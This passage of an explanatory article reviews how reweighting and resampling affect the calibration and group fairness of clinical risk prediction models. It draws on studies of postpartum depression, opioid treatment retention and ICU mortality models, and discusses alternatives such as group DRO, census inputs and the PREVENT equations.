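With Kamiran-Calders weights, the model that includes the group predicts 214 events in the deprived tracts, where 270 happened. The clinic's original model already predicted too few, at 216. With more inputs, the predicted number would fall by less, but it would still fall.

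Many health models leave out race and neighbourhood. The weights then change the model's predictions through other inputs that differ between groups, such as smoking or type of insurance, and the effect on each group is harder to anticipate.

Kamiran-Calders weights can move predictions in the right direction if the records miss many events. Suppose the true prevalence in the deprived tracts is 13.5%, but the recorded prevalence is only 8% there and 9.6% overall. The weights then raise the group's log-odds by 0.20, about a third of the 0.58 needed. Ionescu and colleagues give postpartum depression as a possible case, because women from minority groups are less likely to be screened. But the correction depends on the recorded prevalence elsewhere, not on how many events are missing. If the recorded prevalence in the deprived tracts were 11%, events would still be missing, but the weights would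 lower scores that were already too low.

### Lost calibration after oversampling by outcome

Oversampling by outcome turns a true risk of 10% into a score of about 48%. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues measured this effect with real patients in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). They built models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant from the records of 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. They trained the models on four fifths of the women, with and without a correction for the imbalance, and tested them on the rest.

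The main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount to add to the model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. It was about 0.06 without correction and between −1.32 and −1.50 after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. The shift formula predicts −1.44. With a shift that large, a woman with a true risk of 20% gets a score of about 50%. If surgeons had referred everyone with a score of 30% or more, using the corrected models would have done more harm than good by the net benefit measure.

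The corrections didn't improve the ranking of patients either: every model had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80. At a threshold of 50%, they raised the share of cancers caught from about 30% to about 70%. But lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 19%, the prevalence of cancer in the training data, had much the same effect without changing the predicted probabilities.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, using several types of model. The median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, while the Brier score, where lower is better, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. For a neural network that predicted diabetes among 253,680 US adults, random oversampling raised the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.173. The researchers tested only full balance between events and non-events, and a milder correction might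 worsen the predictions less.

A developer can remove most of the shift by re-estimating the intercept on the original data. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, this brought the median intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03. But resampling, especially with SMOTE, also made the predictions too extreme, which a new intercept can't fix. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, recommends also recalibrating models made of many decision trees whenever their probabilities guide decisions. If the ranking hasn't improved, though, the recalibrated model is roughly what ordinary training would have produced.

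The problem is easy to miss because few researchers check for it. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and found none that reported calibration.

Oversampling by outcome is also poorly suited to correcting a gap between neighbourhoods, because it raises the log-odds by the same amount everywhere rather than specifically for patients in deprived tracts.

### Fewer patients than before

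Unequal weights make estimates less stable, because the result depends more on the patients with large weights. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

With the clinic's group-balancing weights, the squared weights sum to 2,000 × 2.5² + 8,000 × 0.625² = 15,625. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000² ÷ 15,625 = 6,400, which makes confidence intervals for an overall average about 25% wider. The effective sample size is about 9,980 with Kamiran-Calders weights, 9,410 with census shares and 3,820 with oversampling by outcome.

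Weighting makes the deprived group count as 5,000 patients, but the model still has only 2,000 people and 270 events to learn from in that group. If the gap exists because the group has too few records, weighting makes the model follow those records more closely, including their chance patterns.

Small groups make this worse. If only 100 of the 10,000 patients lived in deprived tracts, each would get a weight of 50 and count as much as 99 patients elsewhere, and the effective sample would be 396. A compromise is to use the square root of the usual weights, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe as a robust choice in earlier work on neural networks. In the original clinic example, a patient from a deprived tract would then count twice as much as one from elsewhere, instead of four times, and the effective sample would be 9,000.

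### Networks that fit the data whatever the weights

A simple model can't fit every patient well, and the weights influence which patients it fits poorly. But a large neural network may fit every training record almost perfectly. Each loss is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 2.5 makes little difference.

Byrd and Lipton tested this by training networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with weights that favoured one animal by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, because the network memorised the wrong labels.

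Removing images did change the predictions, even at the end of training. A similar effect may explain a result from Andersen and colleagues. In a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, copying records raised the Brier score only from 0.016 to 0.017, but discarding records raised it to 0.118.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large coefficients, restored some of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. But the strength of the weighting then depends on a penalty that has another purpose. Stopping the training early has the same drawback. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained mathematically why the weights' effect fades.

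Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain why weights help early in training. They trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting changes the order in which the network learns but not the solution it finally reaches.

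Weights can lose their effect when a model fits its training data perfectly, but this is a smaller concern for most health risk models. Logistic regression with a modest number of inputs can't fit thousands of patients perfectly. A neural network that did would give nearly everyone in the training data a score close to 0% or 100%, which is useless as a probability, so developers usually stop training earlier. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies another option, retraining only the last layer of a network. The retrained layer is also too simple to fit everything, so the weights keep their effect.

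### When the weight belongs to the tract

Weights based on an area measure can lower the weight of many poor patients and raise that of many who are better off. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 30% of residents are poor in the deprived tracts and 8% elsewhere. The clinic then has 600 poor patients in the deprived tracts and 640 elsewhere. Group-balancing raises the weight of the first 600 to 2.5 but lowers that of the other 640, more than half of the clinic's poor patients, to 0.625. It also raises the weight of 1,400 better-off residents of the deprived tracts.

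Poor patients as a group still gain, rising from 12.4% to 19% of the total weight. That may be enough if the gap comes from something about the place, such as a distant clinic. If it comes from personal poverty, the weighting is weak and partly misdirected. Weighting by estimated race has a similar problem, because BISG labels many Black patients in rich areas as White, and weights based on those labels would treat them as members of the larger group.

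### What no weight can repair

Reweighting can shift a model's compromise between groups. In the bowel cancer study, the model without race estimated a single effect of family history for everyone, which was too weak for White participants and too strong for Black participants. Giving White participants more weight would strengthen that effect, improving predictions for them but worsening predictions for Black participants.

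Reweighting also forces a compromise when the model lacks a predictor. In the earlier example, patients with the same inputs had a risk of 10% in better-off tracts and 20% in poor ones, and the model predicted 12% for all of them. Group-balancing weights would raise the prediction to 15%, which would still be 5 points too low in poor tracts and would now be 5 points too high in better-off ones. No weights can make the prediction correct in both, because the inputs don't distinguish patients in poor tracts from those in better-off ones.

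Weights also cannot correct a wrong label. If the records missed a patient's heart attack, that patient is labelled healthy, and a weight of 2.5 makes the error count two and a half times as much. In the care-management algorithm, giving Black patients' records more weight might have improved the predictions of their costs, but not of their need for care.

### Training for the worst-off group

Group-balancing sets the weights before training, based only on group size. But a small group may be easier to predict than a large one. Another approach is to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, call this group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

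Their algorithm starts with a weight for each group and updates it throughout training. At each step, it increases the weight of a group in proportion to the exponential of its loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then adjusts the model using the new weights. A group that the model predicts badly gains influence until its loss falls.

The researchers compared ordinary training, group-balancing and group DRO on a set of bird photographs. The smallest group, waterbirds photographed on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Accuracy in the worst-performing group was 64% with ordinary training, 88% with group-balancing and 91% with group DRO. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the figures were 66%, 65% and 78%. Group-balancing did slightly worse than ordinary training on this second task, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group at the expense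 of others.

In very flexible networks, group DRO has the same weakness as fixed weights. If every group's training loss is near zero, there is no worst-off group to help. On celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group was 41% with either ordinary training or group DRO until the researchers added a strong penalty or stopped training early. For simpler models such as logistic regression, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some set of fixed weights gives the same result as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem itself.

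A sicker group usually has a higher loss even if its predictions are right. A model that gave every patient in the clinic the true average risk of their group would have a log loss of 0.40 in the deprived tracts and 0.33 elsewhere. Group DRO would keep giving extra weight to the deprived tracts, even though the predicted averages were already correct. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore also tried a version of group DRO that first subtracts the loss expected from each group's prevalence, in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*.

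A developer may also worry that improving the model's fit for one small group will worsen it for everyone else. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* addresses this by treating the full set of patients as one more group, so that the worst case can be a poor fit across all patients.

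## Does reweighting narrow the gap on health data, and who bears the cost?

Reweighting usually narrows the gap it targets, and most researchers who have tried it on health data report success. The most common choice is Kamiran-Calders weights, which raise scores in the group with fewer recorded events and lower them in the group with more. This can correct underestimated risk in the first group if the records miss many of its cases. If the records are right, it makes the model underestimate illness in the second group.

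### Early successes

Many of these studies measure the gap by disparate impact, which is the share of one group that the model flags divided by the share it flags of the other. A ratio of 1 means the model flags both groups equally often, but it can still be wrong more often about one of them.

In 2021, Park and colleagues built models to predict postpartum depression among women on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. White women had higher recorded rates of depression, and the disparate impact was 0.31, meaning the model flagged Black women less than a third as often as White women. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 review, reports that reweighting raised the ratio to 0.79. The share of depressed women the model caught was 19 percentage points lower for Black women than for White women before reweighting, and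 2 points higher afterwards. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* (Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues, 2023) reports that this reweighting did not lower balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus the balanced error rate.

Two years earlier, *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) tested reweighting on a national survey of medical spending. The IBM researchers trained a model on people surveyed in 2014 and 2015 to predict who would be among the top tenth of spenders in the second year. They applied it to people surveyed in 2015 and 2016 and flagged the tenth with the highest scores. Reweighting raised the share of Black people flagged from 6.8% to 11% and lowered the share of White people flagged from 10.7% to 9.9%.

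In the third study, *Assessing machine learning for fair prediction of ADHD in school pupils*, Ter-Minassian, Viani and colleagues (2022) used linked school and mental health records from south London to predict which of 56,258 pupils would be diagnosed with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They reweighted two groups: white pupils whose first language was English and non-white pupils whose first language was not English.

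| Outcome | Disparate impact before | After | Lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 0.31 | 0.79 | None in balanced accuracy |
| High medical spending | 0.64 | 1.11 | Balanced accuracy from about 73% to 71% |
| ADHD, logistic regression | 0.60 | About 1 | AUC from 0.90 to 0.88 |
| ADHD, random forest | 0.15 | About 1 | AUC from 0.860 to 0.858 |

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because Kamiran-Calders weights remove the recorded difference in prevalence from the training data. A disparate impact near 1 shows that the weights worked as intended, but not that the predictions became more accurate for anyone.

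In the ADHD study, for example, Ter-Minassian and colleagues assumed that the disorder is equally common in all ethnic and language groups, so that lower recorded rates reflect missed diagnoses. They cite evidence of underdiagnosis among ethnic minorities, but their data can't confirm the assumption. They don't report error rates by group, so we can't tell whether the reweighted model missed more white English-speaking children with the disorder. The test set included only 82 pupils with a diagnosis, too few to estimate those rates precisely. The weights also left out pupils who fell between the two groups, such as Black pupils whose first language was English.

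In the spending study, the reweighted model flagged 11% of the Black people in the later survey, but only 7.1% were really among the top spenders, so reweighting made the model worse at predicting cost. However, cost is a poor proxy for need, and the change looks like an improvement when need is measured by chronic conditions. Before reweighting, the Black people the model flagged had an average of 5.18 chronic conditions, compared with 4.89 for the White people. Afterwards, the averages were 4.84 and 4.96, so Black people no longer had to be sicker to get a place. The total number of places was fixed, so White people lost the places that Black people gained.

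In all three studies, the disadvantaged group had fewer recorded events, and there was some reason to think the records understated its needs. These conditions are the most favourable for reweighting.

### A simulation in which the truth is known

With real records, it is hard to tell which groups are harmed when reweighting narrows the gap, because nobody knows the true prevalence in each group. Ionescu and colleagues avoided this problem in their November 2026 study by generating synthetic patients whose outcomes were all recorded correctly.

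The researchers created two groups, A and B. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the patients, and its prevalence was 7%, 10% or 13.5%. Group B's prevalence was always 10%. For each of the six combinations of size and prevalence, the researchers generated 10,000 patients, used 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing, and repeated this 3,000 times. Each time, they trained six kinds of model on the same patients with and without Kamiran-Calders weights: two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. They flagged patients with a predicted risk of at least 50%.

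The weights made almost no difference when the two groups had the same prevalence. When prevalence differed, they narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but partly by raising one group's rate.

Reweighting did the most harm when the sicker group was small. In that case, group A made up 20% of the patients and had a prevalence of 13.5%. Logistic regression without weights missed 30.7% of group A's events and about 41% of group B's. Reweighting cut this gap from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but 74% of the reduction came from missing more events in group A. Group A's miss rate rose to 36.8%, which means 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group, while group B's rate fell by only about 2 points.

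Researchers call it levelling down when a method closes a gap by making results worse for the group that was doing better. In the invented clinic, the model misses 40% of events in the deprived tracts and 30% elsewhere. A developer could close that gap by finding more events in the deprived tracts. Raising the miss rate elsewhere to 40% would also close it, but the model would miss 80 more events and no one would benefit.

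Reweighting does more harm when the sicker group is smaller, because the weights shift a small group's scores further. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

| Size of the sicker group | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Part of the narrowing due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of patients | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% of patients | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
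| 80% of patients | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every model and condition, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen no harm. It changed so little because reweighting mostly shifted missed cases from the majority to the minority. Among 10,000 patients, 2,000 of them in the sicker minority, the minority would have about 16 more missed cases and the majority 17 fewer, by the figures above. Because the minority is a quarter the size of the majority, its increase per patient is about four times the majority's decrease.

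The pattern held for all six models. Reweighting raised the sicker minority's false negative rate by 3.9 points with gradient boosting, the smallest increase, and by 6.2 points with one version of logistic regression, the largest. The decision tree had a gap of only 0.3 points before reweighting and a gap of 4.3 points in the other direction afterwards.

Ordinary logistic regression had the right form for these data, so its scores were accurate for both groups, and the original 10.3-point gap came from the difference in prevalence. Reweighting made the scores inaccurate to equalise the error rates.

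The exact figures don't apply to a real clinic. The simulated models were unusually good, with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.96, and many clinics treat patients at risks far below 50%. The models also used the group as an input, which many health models leave out, and that input was the only thing that distinguished the two groups.

### When the smaller group gains

The same simulation shows why the early studies looked so good. When the 20% minority had the lower prevalence, 7% instead of 10%, reweighting cut its false negative rate by 11.2 points with logistic regression. The majority's rate rose by only 2.0 points, and the gap shrank from 15.8 points to 2.6. The minority's improvement ranged from 4.3 points with the decision tree to 11.5 with penalised logistic regression.

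This still led to about 16 fewer missed cases in the minority and 16 more in the majority per 10,000 patients. If the minority's true prevalence is 7%, its scores are now too high and some of its members will get care they don't need.

The records may miss some cases of postpartum depression, in which case higher scores would correct a harm. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues, 2025) describes how Park and colleagues compared the Medicaid records with population surveys. The comparison suggested that White women's higher recorded rates might reflect better screening and detection, not more depression. If so, the original model had learned to predict diagnosis rather than depression, and the reweighted model was probably closer to Black women's true risk.

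A different definition of the outcome can reverse this. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,430 patients and counted as depressed those who scored above a cut-off on a screening questionnaire. Patients from racial and ethnic minorities had higher rates of positive screens, and the models had lower false negative rates for them. With this outcome, Kamiran-Calders weights would lower minority patients' scores. Ionescu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier study, cite it as a real example of reweighting that helped some groups and led to underestimates for others.

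A developer therefore needs to find out why the recorded rates differ before using the weights. *Preparing for the bedside*, a paper on readying a postpartum depression model for use in a health system, notes that the rates in its records probably showed who had received treatment, not who had been depressed. It tried five remedies, three of them versions of reweighting. Surveys or questionnaires given to everyone can help to show why the rates differ. Without such evidence, the same weights could correct an error in one hospital and create one in another.

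### Three remedies for a gap in opioid treatment

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, August 2026) shows what can happen with real patients when the minority has the higher recorded prevalence. It used records of 366,825 courses of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the US. One task was to predict who would stop treatment early, so that clinics could offer those patients reminders, counselling or help with transport.

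The table compares Kamiran-Calders weights with two other remedies. One keeps changing the weights during training until the groups' error rates are close enough, and the other sets a separate threshold for each group. The table shows the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients, in percentage points. Without a remedy, every model had a higher false positive rate for Black patients.

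| Model | No remedy | Reweighting | Constrained training | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | Not tested | 19.9 |

Reweighting removed most of the gap in all four models. Separate thresholds did better in three of them but largely failed in the neural network. Wang and colleagues think this is because the network's scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, so moving a threshold would change few predictions.

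These gaps are surprisingly large, given that treatment ended early in 60% of Black patients' courses and 53% of White patients', a difference of only 7 points. But the models were weak, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69, so many patients probably had scores close to the threshold. A small difference in scores between the two groups then puts many more people from one group above it. For the same reason, small changes to the scores were enough to nearly close the gap. By the formula for the log-odds shift, the weights lowered Black patients' scores by only about 0.25 and raised White patients' by 0.05.

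Reweighting also changes the share of true cases the model catches, which the false positive rate does not measure. The published ratios and gaps imply that logistic regression without weights flagged about 65% of the Black patients who did not stop early, compared with 35% of the White ones. They also imply that it caught about 82% of the Black patients who did stop, compared with 57% of the White ones. After reweighting, the shares caught differed by only about 5%. Since the weights mainly lower Black patients' scores, much of this narrowing probably came from missing more Black patients who were about to stop. A false alarm mostly wastes a clinic's time, but a missed case can leave a patient without help and at higher risk of relapse or overdose.

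Wang and colleagues report that all three remedies often raised the false positive rate of at least one group. Sometimes the gap between the groups shrank even though the rate rose for both.

The result also depended on how the researchers measured the gap. They write that reweighting reduced the gap in false positive rates between patients under 55 and older ones. In their figures, this gap shrank with logistic regression (from 10.8 points to 2.6) and the random forest (from 8.7 to 0.4), but grew with gradient boosting (from 5.3 to 7.5) and the neural network (from 4.4 to 7.4). Yet gradient boosting and the neural network both seemed to improve when the researchers split patients into three age groups and divided the lowest false positive rate by the highest. That ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.89 with gradient boosting and from 0.81 to 0.87 with the neural network.

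Reweighting had its largest effect on a second task, predicting who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days. Before reweighting, the false positive rate was 33 to 46 percentage points higher for patients over 55 than for younger patients. Reweighting cut this gap to between 2 and 4 points. But among patients who stayed that long, logistic regression still correctly identified a much smaller share in one age group than in another, and the lowest share was 68% of the highest.

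### Fewer false alarms, more missed deaths

A model can miss many patients even when the gap between groups is narrow. The 2022 review includes a model of deaths in intensive care whose false negative rates differed by only 1.6 percentage points between groups after reweighting. That difference could be the same whether the model missed 10% of the deaths or 70%.

In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) examined both the error rates within groups and the gaps between them. They trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care on 17,883 stays at a Boston hospital and tested it on another 4,400, of which 494 ended in death. Reweighting cut the false positive rate to almost zero in every ethnic, gender and insurance group. But the model's sensitivity, the share of deaths it caught, fell to between about 15% and 45% across ethnic groups, compared with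 between 70% and 96% with no correction or with the other methods.

The reweighted model still scored well on accuracy and AUC, although a model that never predicted a death would also have been right for 89% of the patients. Someone who compared only false positive rates might even have chosen the reweighted model as the fairest.

The result may be weaker evidence about reweighting than it seems. If a model is calibrated, at least half of the patients it scores at 50% or more will die, so its false alarms can't outnumber the deaths. With 494 deaths and 3,906 survivors, that limits the false positive rate to about 13%. The unweighted model had rates of roughly 23% to 31%, depending on the patient's insurance, so many of its scores must have been too high. The weights may have brought the scores closer to the true risks, and a lower threshold might then have identified many of the missed deaths.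 Al Noman and colleagues do not report calibration or say which weighting formula they used, so the cause is unclear.

### Correcting one gap can open another

Each patient belongs to several groups, and weights that reduce imbalance in one grouping can worsen it in another. Davoudi and colleagues found this in the records of 14,263 patients who had orthopaedic surgery in Florida. Their model predicted who would have moderate or severe pain the day after surgery, which could help doctors decide whom to offer a nerve block. They linked each patient's address to a census tract and split the tracts into thirds by deprivation.

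Without weights, the false positive rate in the most deprived third was 1.76 times that in the least deprived third, and the rate for non-White patients was 1.36 times that for White patients. Reweighting by deprivation reduced the gap between neighbourhoods but made the racial gap worse. The ratio of false positive rates by race stayed outside the researchers' limits of 0.8 to 1.25, and the ratio of the shares of patients flagged by race moved outside them too. Reweighting by race reduced the racial gap.

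The study doesn't establish why this happened, but a small example shows how it could happen. In the invented clinic, with Kamiran-Calders weights, a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 7.9% in the deprived tracts and 10.7% elsewhere. If half of the Black patients and 15% of the White patients live in the deprived tracts, the average score among people with a true risk of 10% is 9.3% for Black patients and 10.3% for White patients. These averages were equal before reweighting, so reweighting created the racial gap even though the weights were calculated without using race.

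Reweighting by language had a more unexpected effect in the surgery study. Only 229 patients (1.6%) did not speak English, and the original model had no clear gap between them and English speakers. Each ratio below is the figure for non-English speakers divided by the figure for English speakers.

| Measure | Before | After reweighting by language |
|---|---|---|
| Share of high-pain patients caught | 0.91 | 1.35 |
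| False positive rate | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 1.30 |

All three changes favour the non-English speakers, but at least part of the shift came from the model doing worse for English speakers. It caught 82% of the English speakers with high pain before reweighting and at most 74% afterwards, because the ratio between the groups was 1.35 and the model can't catch more than 100% of the non-English speakers. The apparent gain for this small group is suspiciously large, since reweighting adds no information about any patient. The same pattern would appear if the model had memorised these few patients and the test included some of them.

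Al Noman and colleagues cite two other studies that found similar side effects. Yoon and Kwak (2026) predicted deaths in intensive care and found that remedies aimed only at race also changed the results for gender, and vice versa. Lett and colleagues (2025) predicted emergency admissions and found that correcting for combinations of ethnicity and gender gave different results from correcting for each separately.

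Al Noman and colleagues also compared such combinations after applying their own remedy, which retrains the last part of the network on equal numbers of patients from 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The retrained model predicted 81% of deaths among Black patients, but the share varied within that group: 17 of 18 deaths among Black women with Medicare and only 2 of 5 among Black women in the "other" insurance category. Five deaths are too few to prove a gap, but the contrast is a reason to collect more data.

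A developer could calculate weights for every combination, but the groups quickly become too small. Half of the 30 combinations in the intensive-care test data had 45 patients or fewer, and a typical combination had five deaths. If there were six deaths instead of five, the Kamiran-Calders weight of each would be about a sixth lower, so the weights would depend heavily on chance.

In the opioid study, Wang and colleagues also checked combinations such as race and age with their best model, gradient boosting. Encouragingly, the remedies narrowed the gaps in false positive rates between these combinations and lowered the average rate. The researchers don't say in the main article how many more early departures the models missed in each combination, which is where any harm would appear.

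### Why the published success rate is so high

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies published up to November 2022. The studies' own researchers reported success in 30, failure in three and no effect in two. Ten of the studies changed the data before training, mostly by reweighting or resampling, and all ten reported success.

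The review records whether the original researchers considered their method effective, and they had no common definition of success, so its figures do not show that reweighting works 100% of the time, or even 86%. None of the 35 studies tested a remedy in clinical use or asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction would matter to them.

Publication bias probably raises the figure too, as Gadhoumi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 40 teams try a method that works half the time. If all 20 successful teams publish but only 4 of the others do, a reviewer will find 24 studies and a success rate of 83%.

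Researchers can also choose among many measures of fairness. Even if a method has no real effect, each measure has about an even chance of improving slightly, so with five independent measures, the chance that at least one improves is 97%. Real measures overlap, which lowers that chance, but a team that reports only its best measure can still easily show an apparent improvement. Averaging the measures doesn't solve this, because an average can improve while one measure gets worse. That could have happened in one study of health costs in the 2022 review, where reweighting improved the average of four measures from 0.12 to 0.06.

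Disparate impact is an especially easy test for Kamiran-Calders weights to pass, and calibration is a harder one. Only 8 of the 35 studies used calibration to measure fairness.

Sasseville and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in primary care and were similarly favourable, finding reweighting and relabelling among the most promising methods. But both reviews searched up to the same month and include Park and colleagues' postpartum study, so the second is not independent support for the first. In psychiatry, only a handful of teams had tried to correct a model's bias, according to *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*.

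Studies that compare many methods tend to report less positive results. In 2022, Pfohl and colleagues, who had adapted group DRO to allow for each group's prevalence, published a large comparison of ways to improve predictions for the worst-served patients. Few methods did better than ordinary training on all the data. The test was harder than most because a method could not pass just by making predictions worse for the best-served group.

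Ionescu and colleagues recommend that developers check each group's size and prevalence before reweighting, and report each group's error rates alongside the gap. Reporting each group's calibration before and after reweighting would also be useful. In their simulation, these checks would have revealed a drawback that did not show up in overall accuracy.

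## What can be done instead of reweighting?

A developer can give the model new inputs, correct its scores for each group after training, set different thresholds for treatment, or improve the records. When the recorded outcome is wrong, none of these methods can replace changing the label, as was done with the care-management algorithm.

| Remedy | Gap it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Census figures as inputs | A cause of illness that differs between neighbourhoods | Everyone in an area gets the same adjustment |
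| Recalibration by group | Scores too low or too high for a whole group | Needs many recorded events in the group |
| Separate thresholds | Unequal error rates | Patients at equal risk may get different care |
| More or better records | Too few records, or incomplete ones | Time and money |

### Adding census figures as inputs

If patients in poor tracts are sicker than patients elsewhere with the same inputs, a model can learn the difference when neighbourhood deprivation is added as an input. However, large studies have found that adding it improves overall accuracy little.

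Schuler, O’Súilleabháin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Models*, used the records of 2,951,588 adult members of Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. They linked each address to a census tract and added 27 neighbourhood variables, including a deprivation index and measures of transport, crime and access to food. They trained three kinds of model to predict seven outcomes over the next year. The neighbourhood data improved none of the predictions. The best models, neural networks, had an AUC of 0.94 for death and 0.73 for emergency visits with or without the data. For high costs, adding the data lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.84.

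One likely reason is that the models already included 117 groups of diagnoses and a score for expected cost, which reflect much of the health effects of living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood. All the patients also had insurance, so access to care probably varied less than in the general population.

Schuler and colleagues argue, correctly, that if the variables had helped any subgroup, the overall results would have improved slightly too, but that improvement could be too small to see. In the invented clinic, the model's predictions are on average 2.7 points too low for the fifth of patients in deprived tracts. Raising every score there by 2.7 points would remove the average error but would improve the Brier score for the whole clinic by only 0.2 × 0.027², or 0.00015. A correction of that size might not show in a table of AUCs rounded to two decimal places.

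The same limit applies to a study of payments to health plans, *Incorporating machine learning and social determinants of health indicators*. Its models predicted each member's spending in 2017 from data for 2016. A linear model explained 0.327 of the variation in spending with or without census variables, and a machine-learning model explained 0.388 without them and 0.387 with them. Adding them lowered the linear model's average error per person from $6,992 to $6,991. But an insurer gets paid for thousands of members at once, so it matters more whether the total is right for members from deprived areas, which overall fit doesn't measure.

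*Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) linked intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to three public databases on social conditions and built models of death and readmission. The added data did not improve performance for patients in general, but made predictions better calibrated or error rates more equal in some subgroups. The study compared 54 combinations of three tasks, three kinds of model and six patient populations, so chance alone would produce some gains.

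The test was also weak. To protect patients' identities, Yang and colleagues used figures for whole counties, and only for patients from Massachusetts. One database supplied just 56 distinct sets of values for the entire hospital. Averaging over a county hides most of the difference between rich and poor tracts. Yang and colleagues note that earlier studies that used data about each person, instead of the area, generally reported better predictions.

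Neighbourhood may matter more over longer periods, as Schuler and colleagues suggest. They cite a study in which neighbourhood data improved predictions of long-term survival after a heart attack. The cancer-delay model, which gained nothing from such data, predicted only months ahead, whereas heart-risk equations predict ten years ahead.

### PREVENT replaces race with a ZIP code

The Pooled Cohort Equations had separate formulas for Black and White patients. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced PREVENT, which leaves race out and adds kidney function and statin use. Doctors can also enter two more laboratory results and the patient's ZIP code, which the calculator converts to a Social Deprivation Index score. The developers used data on 3.2 million adults, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*.

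Britain's QRISK calculator has instead included the deprivation of the patient's area since 2007, and its developers added ethnicity in 2008.

*Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) compares both scores for 50,123 primary care patients in Nashville, nearly all with the ZIP index. The average ten-year risk was 7.5% with the old equations and 3.6% with PREVENT. Among patients not taking statins, switching to PREVENT but keeping the old threshold of 7.5% would cut the number eligible by 78%.

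Lowering the threshold to 3% would instead raise the number of eligible patients by 27.5%, but eligibility would rise by 32.7% among White patients and fall by 4.7% among Black patients. The old equations gave an average risk of 8.5% for Black patients and 7.5% for White patients, and with PREVENT the difference is only 0.2 percentage points. The 2026 cholesterol guideline uses thresholds of 3% and 5%, so the results at lower thresholds are now the relevant ones.

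The ZIP index offset a little of this change by unexpectedly lowering scores only for patients who were not Black. Wright and colleagues had no data on later heart attacks, so their study shows who would gain or lose a recommendation but not whose score was right.

Other researchers have compared PREVENT with what happened to patients:

- *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* tested both sets of equations on 298,276 patients. The old equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT was well calibrated in most.
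- *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups found good calibration overall, but PREVENT generally overestimated risk for Asian adults and underestimated it for Pacific Islander and White adults.
- Wright and colleagues cite a smaller study in which PREVENT underestimated risk for White, Black and Hispanic people alike.

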